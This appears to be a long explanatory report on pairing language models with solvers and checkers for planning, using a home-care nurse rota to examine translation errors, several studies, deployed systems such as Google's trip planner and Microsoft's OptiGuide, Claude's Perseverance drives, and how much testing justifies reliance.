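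Even a fairly accurate language-model judge is risky in a loop with a planner. Suppose the judge approves 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. If only 5% of the planner's proposals are valid, the judge approves about 48 valid plans and 95 invalid ones out of 1,000 proposals, so two out of three approved plans break a rule. If 90% of the proposals are valid, only about 1% of the approved plans break a rule. The judge's approval is therefore least reliable when the planner is weak and most needs checking.

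Programs also contain errors. Gundawar and colleagues found that Natural Plan's scoring code for meeting times accepted only one stored answer, even when a request had several correct ones, so they rewrote the code. This kind of error is easier to fix than a judge's because a programmer can correct it once for all later plans.

Language-model judges can still improve results without guaranteeing them. Removing the stage of LLMFP in which the model reviews its own work lowered GPT-4o's rate of optimal plans on shift staffing from 92.2% to 27.3%, but didn't change the rate for dividing work among robots. The reviewing model had the solver's output to examine, which may reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the code.

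Kambhampati and colleagues sensibly suggest that programs should check hard constraints, while language models may comment on style and preferences. A model could flag that a rota gives P1 too many different nurses in a month, but it couldn't override the program that adds up the hours.

### Three objections

The most practical objection is that someone has to describe the rules of each new field. Hao and colleagues admit that formulating a problem from scratch takes time, but they reply that developers do this once, after which users only type requests. LLMFP goes further and does without task-specific examples, though it still needs a clear and complete description of the task. Adding one task-specific example raised its success on the coffee problem by 24 points, so work on the domain evidently still helps.

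Models can also write checkers. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write them, and after small corrections they worked as well as the benchmark's own. A home-care service would have no existing checkers to compare with, so it would need someone who knows the rules to test the new ones on difficult cases, such as a day of exactly 210 minutes.

Solving time is the second concern. With two nurses, each extra patient doubles the number of allocations, from 16 for four patients to about a trillion for 40. Solvers rule out most of these without examining each one, but they are not guaranteed to finish quickly. The travel requests were manageable. For 179 of the 180 requests in one test, the solver took 38 seconds on average, while the language model took about three and a half minutes to write the formal problem. The whole process cost $0.74 per request. For larger problems, developers can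 use a solver specialised in linear arithmetic, try promising options first or accept a valid plan that may not be the best.

The third objection is that nobody can formalise everything that makes a plan good. Kambhampati and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer checkers to solvers. A solver needs every constraint written in its own notation, whereas a checker can be a program, a simulator or a person. They compare using checkers to planning a space mission, where each specialist reviews the same plan and either objects or lets it pass.

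A solver can also leave such matters to someone else by listing several valid plans. In the nurse example, the dispatcher or a language model could choose among the five valid allocations, taking account of anything the formal problem leaves out. A poor choice might upset P1, but it couldn't send an unqualified nurse to P3 or put either nurse over the limit. This works less well when there are millions of valid plans and the solver lists only a handful, because the best one may be left out.

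### What solvers add when models can plan

The claim in Kambhampati and colleagues' title that language models can't plan no longer holds for formal tasks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues showed. The experiments with solvers and checkers in this section all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how much either tool would help a current model. The gain from a solver, which took GPT-4 from 4.4% to 90.2%, would certainly be smaller for a model that already gets most plans right.

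Better language models help both designs. They write more accurate formal problems, as the difference between Mistral-Large and GPT-4 suggests, and they need fewer rounds to satisfy a set of checkers. The design with checkers probably gains more. If nine in ten proposals are valid, most requests need only one round. The operator also only has to write the tests, not a complete model of the problem, so a strong language model with good checkers may be the simpler choice for many services.

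Solvers would keep two advantages even if language models succeeded more often. One is that they can prove a plan is the best available by a stated measure. A checker can confirm that a schedule is legal and add up its cost, but it can't determine whether a cheaper one exists. Such proof matters little when scheduling four patients for one day, but it matters a great deal to a company that pays hundreds of nurses.

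The other is proof that a request is impossible, together with the reason. A strong model may well notice that A can't visit P1, P2 and P3, but its answer would be a judgement rather than a proof, and the service might cancel a visit because of it. A system can combine the two designs by having the model propose plans and checkers test them, and calling the solver only when several rounds have failed. The dispatcher then learns either that a plan exists after all or which constraints conflict. If there is a conflict, she can ask P1's or P2's family whether they would accept B.

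## How can we tell that the formal problem is the one the user meant?

A solver guarantees that a plan satisfies the formal problem, but it has no access to the user's request. If the language model translates the request wrongly, the system can return a correct solution to the wrong problem, and nothing in the solver's output will reveal the mistake.

### Translations that run but are wrong

The home-care problem has five valid allocations. If the dispatcher says that P1 would rather have A and the model records this preference as a rule, a₁ = 1, only one allocation remains, and it sends P2 and P4 to B. If P2 has the stronger reason for wanting A, the dispatcher will not see the plan she needs, which would give A to P2.

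The model might instead omit the constraint that only A may treat P3. This doubles the number of permitted allocations to ten, and a solver designed to satisfy wishes will choose one of the five that assign B to P3.

Both versions run without an error message. *SemOPT* (2026) calls this a semantic error, as distinct from an error that appears when the program runs or the solver rejects it. Many systems repair faulty programs by sending error messages back to the model, but the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that this addresses only 21% to 31% of failures. In one test on problems that combined several requirements, 91.1% of the programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5% stated the right problem.

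A small change in wording can make the formal problem differ from the one the user meant. *OptArgus* (2026) gives the example of a model that weakens an exact rule into an "at most" rule. If "every patient gets exactly one nurse" becomes "at most one", the solver can assign P1 and P2 to nurse A and leave P3 without a visit. *OptArgus* also warns that a correct answer doesn't prove the translation is right. If the penalty is 3 for disappointing P1 and 1 for disappointing P2, the correct problem and the one that turns P1's wish into a rule have the same best plan with the same score. The results differ only when the penalty for disappointing P2 is larger.

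Recent models still make such errors. In *FrontierOR* (2026), which tested models on large optimisation problems, wrongly specified constraints made up 39.1% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.6's solver programs, more than any other category. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, ordinary programming errors were the largest category. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often each model failed.

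### What one extra sentence does

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how well models perform when a familiar problem has an unfamiliar condition added. They took 100 block-stacking problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house, and added to each a handwritten constraint of one of four kinds, averaging about 16 words. In the example below, a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block lies beside them, and the task is to reverse the stack. Without a constraint, this takes four steps.

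| What the constraint changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | All three blocks begin on the table | Two steps are enough |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | Two steps are enough |
| Actions | After moving red, you must move yellow next | The plan needs six steps |
| Permitted situations | No stack may ever be more than one block high | No plan exists |

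The models either wrote the plan themselves or wrote a formal problem for a solver. To write the formal problem, a model had to specify both the rules of the domain and the particular task, given only the names and parameters of the actions. The researchers tried standard PDDL, the later version PDDL3, code for an SMT solver and linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for conditions over time, such as one event always coming before another. A validation program then checked the resulting plan.

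Adding a constraint lowered success in every comparison and often halved it. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost about 30%. Overall, the models did better when they planned directly, with and without constraints. Formalising was competitive with direct planning for Gemini and the larger DeepSeek models, and when models had up to three chances to fix code that produced an error message. After those repairs, most of the remaining faults were semantic. The models did worse with PDDL3, which has special syntax for constraints, than with standard PDDL because they made more syntax errors.

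This is compatible with the large gains from solvers on TravelPlanner, where Hao and colleagues gave their model three worked travel examples written by people. Solvers are also most useful when the search is hard, and the block problems here had at most 15 blocks, so a solver could save less searching.

Huang and colleagues also tried problems with 50 blocks, and problems in which meaningless words replaced all the names. Without added constraints, formalising was more robust than direct planning on both. Adding constraints removed this advantage. The success rates of the DeepSeek models that had done well on the large problems fell by more than half, and every model's success rate at formalising the renamed problems fell by at least two thirds. A model translating a dispatcher's request is therefore more likely to fail on special conditions than on a long list of ordinary visits.

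The true share of faithful translations may be lower than these results suggest, because the scoring accepts any correct plan, even one that came from a wrong formal problem. The researchers checked 20 samples for such cases, found none and called the rate negligible, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

### Short requests that describe large problems

"Every patient north of the river gets two visits a week" is one sentence, but for 400 patients it means 800 visits. A model that writes the formal problem line by line has to get every visit right. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write a short Python program. The program contains the repeated pattern and generates the PDDL file, which goes to a planner.

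The tests used 270 short descriptions in four domains: stacking blocks, running lifts, delivering packages and serving sandwiches to children. The descriptions stayed about the same length as the problems grew to as many as 100 blocks, floors, locations or children. Direct planning almost always failed. The program-writing method beat ordinary formalising in nearly every domain, especially on the larger problems. The two strongest models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had no trouble with the increase in size. In the sandwich and lift domains, ordinary formalising used up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens on complex problems.

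The need for the method depends on the model and the size of the problem. When the two strongest models formalised problems in the ordinary way, they got 80% and 90% of the sandwich problems right with 300 children, but they couldn't complete problems with 1,000. Simply translating one sentence at a time also helped a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, raising its success rate from 30% to 100% on 100-block problems that listed every fact separately.

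When a model writes a program to generate the formal problem, the kind of error to look for also changes. In one sandwich problem, the Qwen model had to assign children to three tables. Child 1 belonged at the third table, but the model's formula divided the children into equal groups in order and put her at the first. A mistake in a loop can affect hundreds of visits at once, but a supervisor can read a ten-line loop much more easily than 800 lines of PDDL.

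The method suits the benchmark because the benchmark's problems follow regular patterns. A real list of patients has exceptions, such as a patient who moved last week, and each needs its own line. Jiang and colleagues also supplied a correct domain file, so the models only had to describe the task.

### Ways to test a translation

If an expert has already written the correct formal problem, a program can check whether the model's version means the same thing. This is harder than comparing the text, because the same problem can be written correctly in many ways. For example, if there are only two blocks, the goal "red on blue" already implies that blue is on the table, so a version that adds this fact describes the same goal.

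*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that allows for such differences. It turns the generated problem and the reference problem into graphs of objects and facts, adds every fact that the goals imply, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the graphs are identical. The dataset contains 145,918 descriptions with reference problems, drawn from three puzzle domains. Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. That result is now mostly outdated. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference exactly on block problems of every size up to 100 blocks, at least when the description listed each fact.

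Comparing translations with a reference can show which translator is better, but it can't check a new request, because nobody has written a reference for it yet. The *Planetarium* test also assumes that both versions share a correct domain file and that the problem involves no numbers. In the nurses' PDDL, the domain file contains the 210-minute limit and the requirement that a nurse be qualified. The test could catch a false statement that B is qualified for P3, but not a domain file that omits the qualification requirement.

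**Testing with known plans.** The service can keep some plans already known to be good or bad and check that the formal problem accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. The table shows five plans checked against three faulty translations. In each plan, B takes the patients that A doesn't.

| A's patients | Correct verdict | P1's wish made a rule | Qualification rule missing | "Less than 210" instead of "at most 210" |
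|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P3 | Accept | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| P2, P3 | Accept | Wrongly rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| P2, P3, P4 (210 min) | Accept | Wrongly rejects | Accepts | Wrongly rejects |
| P1, P2 | Reject | Rejects | Wrongly accepts | Rejects |
| P1, P2, P3 (240 min) | Reject | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The top and bottom rows reveal none of the errors. Good plans reveal rules that are too strict, especially if they are unusual or right at a limit. Bad plans reveal missing rules, but each should break only one rule, because otherwise another rule may reject it and hide the gap. These tests miss any rule that nobody thought to include.

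Tests that solve the formal problem and check only the resulting plan are weaker, because they can miss a translation that is too strict. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that if the task is to find any valid plan, an overly strict translation still counts as correct as long as it permits one. The version that forces A to visit P1 would therefore pass.

A model can translate the formal problem back into plain language for the user to confirm. If the dispatcher reads "A must visit P1", she can object that this was only a wish. A forgotten rule is harder to spot, since she has to notice that a sentence is missing. The check can also miss an ambiguous phrase if the same phrase appears in both the user's request and the translation. One university administrator found that a planning system had taken "one year" to mean twelve months, while she meant the nine-month academic year. The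 words "one year" would have looked right to her in a confirmation message. And if a language model writes the message, it may describe what the rule was supposed to mean instead of what the formula requires.

One check is to have two models translate the same request independently and then have a solver search for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. If only one version includes the qualification rule, the solver might return the plan that sends A to P1 and P2, and B to the others. The dispatcher can see what is wrong with that plan without reading any formulas.

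If two models each get the translation wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, their translations always agree, and comparing them catches none of the errors. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry, since Zuo and colleagues found that the models consistently added object types to the block and ball-carrying problems, although the domain file in the prompt used none. They suspect the types came from other versions of the problems in the training data. Two models with no information about the service's unwritten rules will also leave out the same ones.

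*Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes ReLoop, a method that alters a constraint and checks whether the best score changes. If B were also qualified for P3, the service could satisfy both P1 and P2, so the penalty should fall to zero. If the penalty was already zero, the qualification rule is probably missing. In ReLoop's tests, the method raised the share of correct formal problems from 22.6% to 31.1% for a version of Claude Opus, so most translations were still wrong. The test can also raise false alarms. In the nurse example, increasing the limit from 210 minutes to 220 doesn't change the score even if the limit is included correctly, because no other allocation becomes possible. The test also misses a constraint that contains the wrong number if altering it still changes the score.

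These tests compare a translation with something a person knows, whether a reference, a set of plans or an intention, so they can't reveal a condition that the person checking has also forgotten.

### Who decides which conditions are hard?

Requests rarely make clear whether a condition is a constraint or a preference. "P1 needs A" might describe a medical requirement or a strong preference, and a model that guesses wrong produces one of the faulty problems above. Lee and colleagues' system, U-Define, leaves this decision to the user.

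The system works as follows.

1. The user types each condition in ordinary language and marks it as hard or soft.
2. A language model translates the hard ones into LTL and then back into plain language. The user can delete a rule that looks wrong and enter it again.
3. GPT-4 writes three candidate plans.
4. A language model translates each plan into the notation of a model checker, a program that tests every state of the plan against the hard rules. It lists the rules the plan breaks.
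5. Another language model rates the plan from one to five stars on the soft conditions and explains its rating.
6. The user picks a plan and can change the conditions for another round.

The check on hard rules relies on translations of both the rule and the plan, but the user confirms only the rule's translation. If the plan's translation is wrong, the model checker examines a different plan from the one the user sees. In one test, the model recorded a step for dicing tomatoes as mixing instead of cutting. The checker would then have skipped that step when applying a rule about what must happen before any cutting.

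Lee and colleagues report 83.12% accuracy for 36 translated rules and 97.4% for three translated plans. These figures measure how similar the text was to a version the researchers wrote, not what share was correct. Changing "at most 210" to "less than 210" alters few characters but rules out a legal day at exactly 210. In 13 instances, the model used the wrong name for a condition, so the checker may search for an event that never appears in the plan. In another case, the model translated a rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking as one that the cook must get a snack at some point.

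Twelve everyday users tried U-Define for planning a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each used the full system and three reduced versions. The table shows the statistically significant differences between each reduced version and the full one.

| What the reduced version lacked | Usefulness and satisfaction | Changes users made to conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft conditions | Lower | More |
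| Hard conditions | No clear difference | More |
| Soft conditions | Lower | Fewer |

Each check of the hard rules took about three minutes and users felt less inclined to experiment, so the fewer changes in the last row don't mean that planning was easier. Participants rated the system no harder to use with both types of condition added.

The study gives reasonable evidence that people find the distinction natural and helpful. It gives much less evidence about whether their plans were correct, because the main measures were opinions and the number of changes. Half the participants were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one used the term "deal breaker" for a rule that the system repeatedly failed to check. Another participant saw a plan receive five stars even though it broke hard rules.

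The labels also create a risk. Five participants moved a preference into the hard category after a plan failed to satisfy it. A dispatcher who did this for both P1 and P2 would make the day impossible to staff. A system could reduce this risk by having the solver show which plans a condition would rule out before the user marks it as hard.

Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and an accountant, then used U-Define for tasks from their own work. They relied mostly on hard rules, many of which didn't fit LTL, the system's notation. LTL can express "paint the walls before installing the toilet", but not a budget of $3,500, which requires arithmetic. As a result, checks failed more often than in the other study. The professionals also struggled to list all their rules, because they followed many of them out of habit. The formal problem can therefore omit some of an expert's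 knowledge even when the expert writes the conditions.

Even if users can choose the labels, not every user should control every label. A dispatcher can decide how much P1's wish matters, but she shouldn't be able to turn the legal limit on hours into a preference. The service could fix the labels on such rules in advance and let users change only the rest.

### Turning vague wishes into numbers

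Soft conditions raise a different translation problem, because a solver needs numbers and people rarely think in them. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa et al., 2025) uses conversation to produce the numbers. A traveller might say she wants to learn about history and see as many places as possible. GPT-4 suggests places, and she selects the ones that interest her. GPT-4 then scores each place from 0 to 10 for how well it suits her and estimates how long she should stay. Travel times come from Google Maps, and she enters the total time limit herself.

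The solver chooses places and a route that maximise

total score − 0.1 × total hours

while keeping the total hours, including travel, within the limit. The traveller can then revise her wishes and run it again.

Small differences in the scores a model assigns can change which plan the solver chooses. Suppose a traveller has three hours, and a museum would take all of them, while a market and a church would take an hour and a half each, including travel. If the model scores the museum 8, the market 5 and the church 4, the solver chooses the market and the church, by 9 points to 8. If the model scores the museum 10 instead, the solver chooses the museum. The traveller may have said only that she likes art, which doesn't settle whether the museum should get an 8 or a 10.

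Twelve people used two versions of LAPPI and a set of ordinary tools, including Google Maps and ChatGPT, to plan a day of sightseeing in cities they had never visited. The only difference between the versions, whether one or two language models suggested places, had no significant effect. People found LAPPI more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools, were more confident in the resulting plans, and thought its suggested places reflected their preferences better. But they didn't rate the finished plans as a significantly better reflection of their preferences. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

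All 24 of LAPPI's plans met the time limit, compared with 8 of the 12 that people made with ordinary tools. When GPT-4 received the same places, scores and times and had to find the route itself, it met the limit 23 of 24 times, but its plans had lower total scores and visited fewer places. This shows that the solver searched better, but because a language model had supplied the scores, it doesn't show that travellers would have enjoyed the solver's plans more.

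A plan also stays within the time limit only if the model's estimates of visit lengths are right. LAPPI's plans left about 33 minutes unused on average and included between four and five places. If each visit ran ten minutes over, a typical plan would exceed the limit.

LAPPI avoids many of the errors described above because its designers wrote the constraints in advance, and the language model only fills in places and numbers. The model can't omit the time limit or turn it into a preference. But if a traveller asks for an early lunch or mentions a tight budget, the program has no constraint to represent that. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that a future version could let the model write new constraints during the conversation. That would make the system more flexible, but each new constraint would need the same tests as any other translation.

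## What have real planning systems handed to language models?

The organisations that have described their planning systems in detail have mostly given language models a limited job. In Google's trip planner, a model drafts the itinerary and an optimiser changes it. At Microsoft, a model answers questions about a shipping plan that a solver computes. In a factory prototype, a model proposes changes to the data that a solver reads. In the boldest use, Anthropic's model Claude planned the route for two drives by NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in December 2025. Models have therefore not always been given less authority where errors are more serious or harder to undo.

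| System | What the model decides | What other software decides | Who approves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google trip planner | Which activities suit the request and how much each matters | The final selection and timetable | The traveller | In service |
| Microsoft cloud supply chain | How to turn a planner's question into code and explain the answer | Which servers go where, and when | Planners | In service |
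| Factory assistant | What a request means and what change might make it possible | Whether a plan exists, and what it is | The user, at three points | Laboratory prototype |
| Perseverance drives | The route, as a series of waypoints | The rover's exact path between waypoints | Rover drivers | Demonstration of two drives |

### Google's trip planner

Google Search has a feature that suggests day-by-day itineraries. Zhai and Awasthi (2025) explain in *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* that language models are good at judging whether a restaurant suits children but less reliable with timetables. Google therefore treats the model's plan as a starting point.

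1. A version of Gemini drafts a list of activities, with a suggested length for each and a rating of its importance to the request.
2. The system looks up current opening hours and travel times, and searches for substitute activities.
3. For each possible set of activities in a day, up to a maximum size, a program finds the best timetable. It scores the day mainly on its similarity to the draft and its feasibility.
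4. Another program looks for the combination of days with the highest total score, without using any activity twice. It starts from the draft and exchanges activities between pairs of days as long as this raises the total.

In one example, the draft schedules a visit to a science museum after closing time. The optimiser moves the visit to an earlier time on another day, which leaves room to move a hike to an earlier day with activities nearby.

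The program can check every possible timetable for a single day because a day has few activities. It can't do this for the whole trip, so it may miss the best itinerary, though a traveller would probably never notice the difference. Suppose the ideal change moves a museum from day 1 to day 2, a hike from day 2 to day 3 and a market from day 3 to day 1. The program swaps two activities at a time, so it will find this change only if each swap along the way also improves the score.

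Feasibility is more important, and here it is part of a score. Zhai and Awasthi say that a completely infeasible day would score zero, but don't say how the program scores a slightly infeasible one. If such a day can earn points for resembling the draft, it could outscore a feasible day, just as an illegal rota could outscore a legal one when its penalty was too small.

The published examples show what Gemini and the optimiser can each contribute, but Google gives no figure for how often the finished itineraries fail. Asked for a weekend of lesser-known museums in New York, the full system suggested places such as the New York Transit Museum. Without Gemini's draft, it also included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim, which the request was meant to exclude. In a San Francisco example, the optimiser corrected a draft that sent the traveller back and forth across the city.

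According to Google's *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you*, Gemini can now use more personal information, including flight and hotel confirmations from a person's email and food pictures they have saved. A flight confirmation is a good source for a hard constraint because it gives an exact time, but a picture of a meal is much weaker evidence of what someone wants to eat on holiday.

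Outside reports are mostly anecdotal. In the Miami Herald's *A tech writer puts Google's AI to the test*, a New York Times columnist found Gemini useful for planning flights, activities and routes, but it omitted underwear from his packing list. Trip.com has published how often users accepted its planner's itineraries. Acceptance doesn't show that an itinerary was valid, though, because a traveller may discover only on arrival that a museum is closed.

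### Microsoft's assistant for supply-chain planners

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, has more than 400 data centres, and new servers have to reach them on time. Until 2020, planners used spreadsheets to choose a supplier, a data centre and a delivery date for each request, within limits on stock, labour, power and space. INFORMS's *Microsoft Cloud Supply Chain* gives the company's own account of how an optimiser replaced the spreadsheets. (INFORMS is a professional society for operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions.) Many of the constraints existed only as planners' working knowledge, so the developers had to get these from the planners before they could state the problem.

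One program now allocates servers across all requests each day, and another adjusts data centres and delivery dates as new information arrives. Business experts oversee the plans and change them where necessary. The language model helps these experts understand what the optimiser has done. They asked, for example, why it had chosen one supplier over another or what would happen if a delivery came a week earlier. Answers used to take 2.5 days on average, partly because engineers often had to run the optimiser again.

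Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, introduced a system called OptiGuide to answer such questions.

1. OptiGuide adds example questions, with the code that answers them, to the planner's question.
2. The language model writes code, which for a what-if question usually makes a small change to the optimiser's problem.
3. A safeguard tests whether the code is valid. If it isn't, the model tries again or the planner gets an error message.
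4. The solver works out a new plan with the change in place.
5. The language model puts the result into words.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coffee company. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 couldn't ship to roastery 2, and the language model adds one line of code that sets the quantity on that route to zero. The system uses the resulting plan only for comparison and leaves the current plan unchanged.

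Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five kinds of problem, including assigning workers to jobs. They grouped similar questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and the model passed a set only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the percentage of sets it passed when the researchers chose the examples in the prompt at random.

| Examples in the prompt | Examples of the same type of question | Examples of other types |
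|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 66 |
| 3 | 90 | 74 |
| 5 | 92 | 78 |
| 10 | 93 | 84 |

This measure is strict because one wrong answer fails a whole set of 20 questions. If the model passes 93% of sets, it answers at least 93% of individual questions correctly, and could answer as many as 99.65% correctly if every failed set contained just one mistake. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar types of question is more worrying, because planners won't limit themselves to questions the developers expected.

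Simchi-Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, say that the company's assistant began with the most common what-if questions and that the company planned to widen its coverage while monitoring accuracy. They report that it was around 90% accurate in use. The account published by INFORMS gives no error rate.

The safeguard catches code that doesn't run, but Li and colleagues saw code that ran and gave a completely wrong answer, for example because it had matched the wrong names. Ambiguous questions can also lead to wrong answers. If a planner asks whether a delivery can arrive "fifteen days earlier", the model has to guess whether that means earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline.

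A wrong answer can mislead someone into making a bad change to the plan, even though it can't change the plan directly. Suppose the home-care service uses this design, and its current rota gives P1 and P3 to nurse A. The dispatcher asks whether A could also take P2. The model should require A to visit both P1 and P2, and the solver would then report that no plan exists. If the model requires only the visit to P2, the solver finds a valid plan that moves P1 to B. If the dispatcher is then told only "yes", they may add P2 to A's list by hand and create the 240-minute day. The service could prevent this by checking manual changes against the same constraints it applies to the solver's plans.

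Microsoft says the assistant cut the average response time from 2.5 days to almost nothing. It also says the whole planning system halved cycle times and saves tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These are the company's own figures, and the savings include the optimiser's contribution, so they don't measure the language model's value.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues plan to give the model more tasks. For example, a planner might report that a winter storm has closed a factory for seven days and ask for a new plan that avoids that factory. The researchers are more cautious about letting a model formulate a whole problem from a description. In their experience, a model could handle simple supply chains but could not reliably model an industrial one, and they had no adequate tools for validating the result.

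### A factory assistant that can change the solver's data

The factory assistant by Vieira da Silva and colleagues has more control over the formal problem than Microsoft's OptiGuide. OptiGuide makes a temporary change to answer a question, whereas the factory assistant can change the stored description of what the machines can do and what the user has requested. The solver then plans from the new description.

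This is useful when conditions change. In one test, a user reported a defective conveyor. The assistant found the conveyor's entry and deleted it, and the solver produced a plan that used other equipment. But if the assistant deleted the wrong entry, the solver could send parts to the broken conveyor and still satisfy every constraint it had. Someone also has to restore the entry after the conveyor is repaired.

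A person therefore has to confirm the goal before planning starts and approve any change that is meant to resolve a conflict or that follows a reported breakdown. The researchers fixed these checks in the workflow because a model that chose its own sequence of steps might change the data before reaching them.

They tested the assistant on a modular production system in their laboratory, using GPT-4o mini for most of the work and the larger GPT-4o to analyse conflicts. They ran each question about the machines once and all the other cases five times.

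| Test | Cases | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the machines | 10 | 9 |
| Planning a feasible request | 4 | 4 |
| Explaining an impossible request and proposing a repair | 4 | 3 |
| Applying approved changes and finding a new plan | 5 | 5 |

The perfect score in the last row means only that, in every run, the system made the change and the solver then found a plan. The plan might no longer do what the user wanted. One case was based on the request to move and drill a part, in which the assistant's proposal had sometimes defeated the purpose of the transport step. The request asked for a depth of 2 mm, but the drilling module accepted only 5 to 10 mm. The assistant proposed changing the depth to 5 mm, which makes the problem solvable but produces a different part from the one ordered.

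The tests show that the assistant waits for approval before it changes anything, but they did not include ordinary users. A factory worker might well accept "adjust the depth to 5 mm" as a technical correction without realising that it changes the order.

### Two drives on Mars

A route for Perseverance has to be right before the rover starts moving, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, too long for anyone on Earth to steer it around a rock. Some mistakes are also permanent. NASA's earlier rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

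Specialists called rover drivers normally study images of the terrain and lay out waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reports that Claude did this for the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL operates the rover and worked with Anthropic on the demonstration. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

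JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. Its announcement says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". But Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving, and later made minor changes to its plans. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers divided it more finely because photographs from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* also reports a few manual changes after the simulation.

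The rover's own software also made decisions during the drives. Its navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints but can't see far enough to plan a long route. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover choosing among possible paths on 10 December. AutoNav is much more established than the use of Claude. Farkas (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*, reports that AutoNav has handled over 90% of the distance Perseverance has driven, between waypoints that scientists on Earth set. Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, and the two drives with Claude's waypoints make up about 1% of that total.

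The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. These drives show that a language model can produce a usable route on another planet, with expert preparation and review. They are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that failed one time in four would still complete both drives 56% of the time. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many waypoints the drivers changed, whether earlier drafts failed in the simulation, or how a human driver would have planned the same ground.

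Anthropic also says the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. That is a forecast rather than a measurement, reported by the company that sells the model. Anthropic doesn't say whether the estimate includes the time spent preparing information for Claude and reviewing its plans.

### Do costlier errors mean a smaller role?

Comparing Google with Microsoft supports the idea. Gemini's draft shapes the whole trip, but a bad itinerary may spoil an afternoon. OptiGuide only answers questions about the server plan, where a mistake can delay expensive equipment. Li and colleagues explain their caution in similar terms, writing that letting users change the optimiser's plans through the language model would require more comprehensive safeguards against costly mistakes. The factory assistant can propose lasting changes to the solver's data, but so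 far a mistake affects only a laboratory.

Perseverance is an exception, because Claude wrote the route itself even though an error there could be the hardest of all to undo. The main difference may be what each organisation already had. Microsoft had an optimiser that could weigh thousands of requests, so a language model had little to add to the decisions. JPL relied on people to interpret images and choose a route, and much of that judgement is hard to write down as constraints, so a model that can read images and write code could take over a larger share of the work. A home-care service is more like Microsoft, because its rules on hours and qualifications are easy to state as constraints.

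Plans were checked more when errors would do more harm. In Google's system, software repairs the itinerary and the traveller decides whether to follow it. Claude's route was tested in a simulation of the rover and reviewed by the rover's drivers, and AutoNav could still steer around obstacles on the way. JPL could manage this much checking for two drives. If Claude planned every drive, the drivers would have to review far more routes, and the promised time savings would depend partly on how carefully they reviewed them.

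This explanation is tentative because it rests on only four systems. They differ in many ways besides the consequences of errors, and two of them are not in regular use. Most of the accounts were written by the organisations that built the systems or supplied the models. None describes a plan that caused serious harm, but companies have more reason to publicise a successful drive than a bad itinerary or a misleading answer to a planner. Outsiders cannot tell which division of work is safest without failure rates from regular use.

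## What would justify relying on such a system?

A home-care service considering an automated rota needs to know how often a bad plan would reach a nurse or a patient, and what would happen then. The organisations that already run such systems haven't published a failure rate it could use. The service therefore has to produce most of the evidence itself, by testing the planner and checker together on its own work. It also needs safeguards for the bad plans that the checker misses.

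### How much testing is enough?

Suppose the service tests the system on 300 plans and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A service that makes 1,000 plans a day could pass this test and still issue about ten bad plans a day.

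In general, n plans without a failure leave a failure rate p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n.

| Plans tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Bad plans at 1,000 plans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 90,000 | 0.003% | 1 a month |

A single failure among the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the service then corrects the fault, it needs to test the system on new cases to bring the limit back to 1%. A clean result on the same 300 isn't enough, because the correction was made to fit them.

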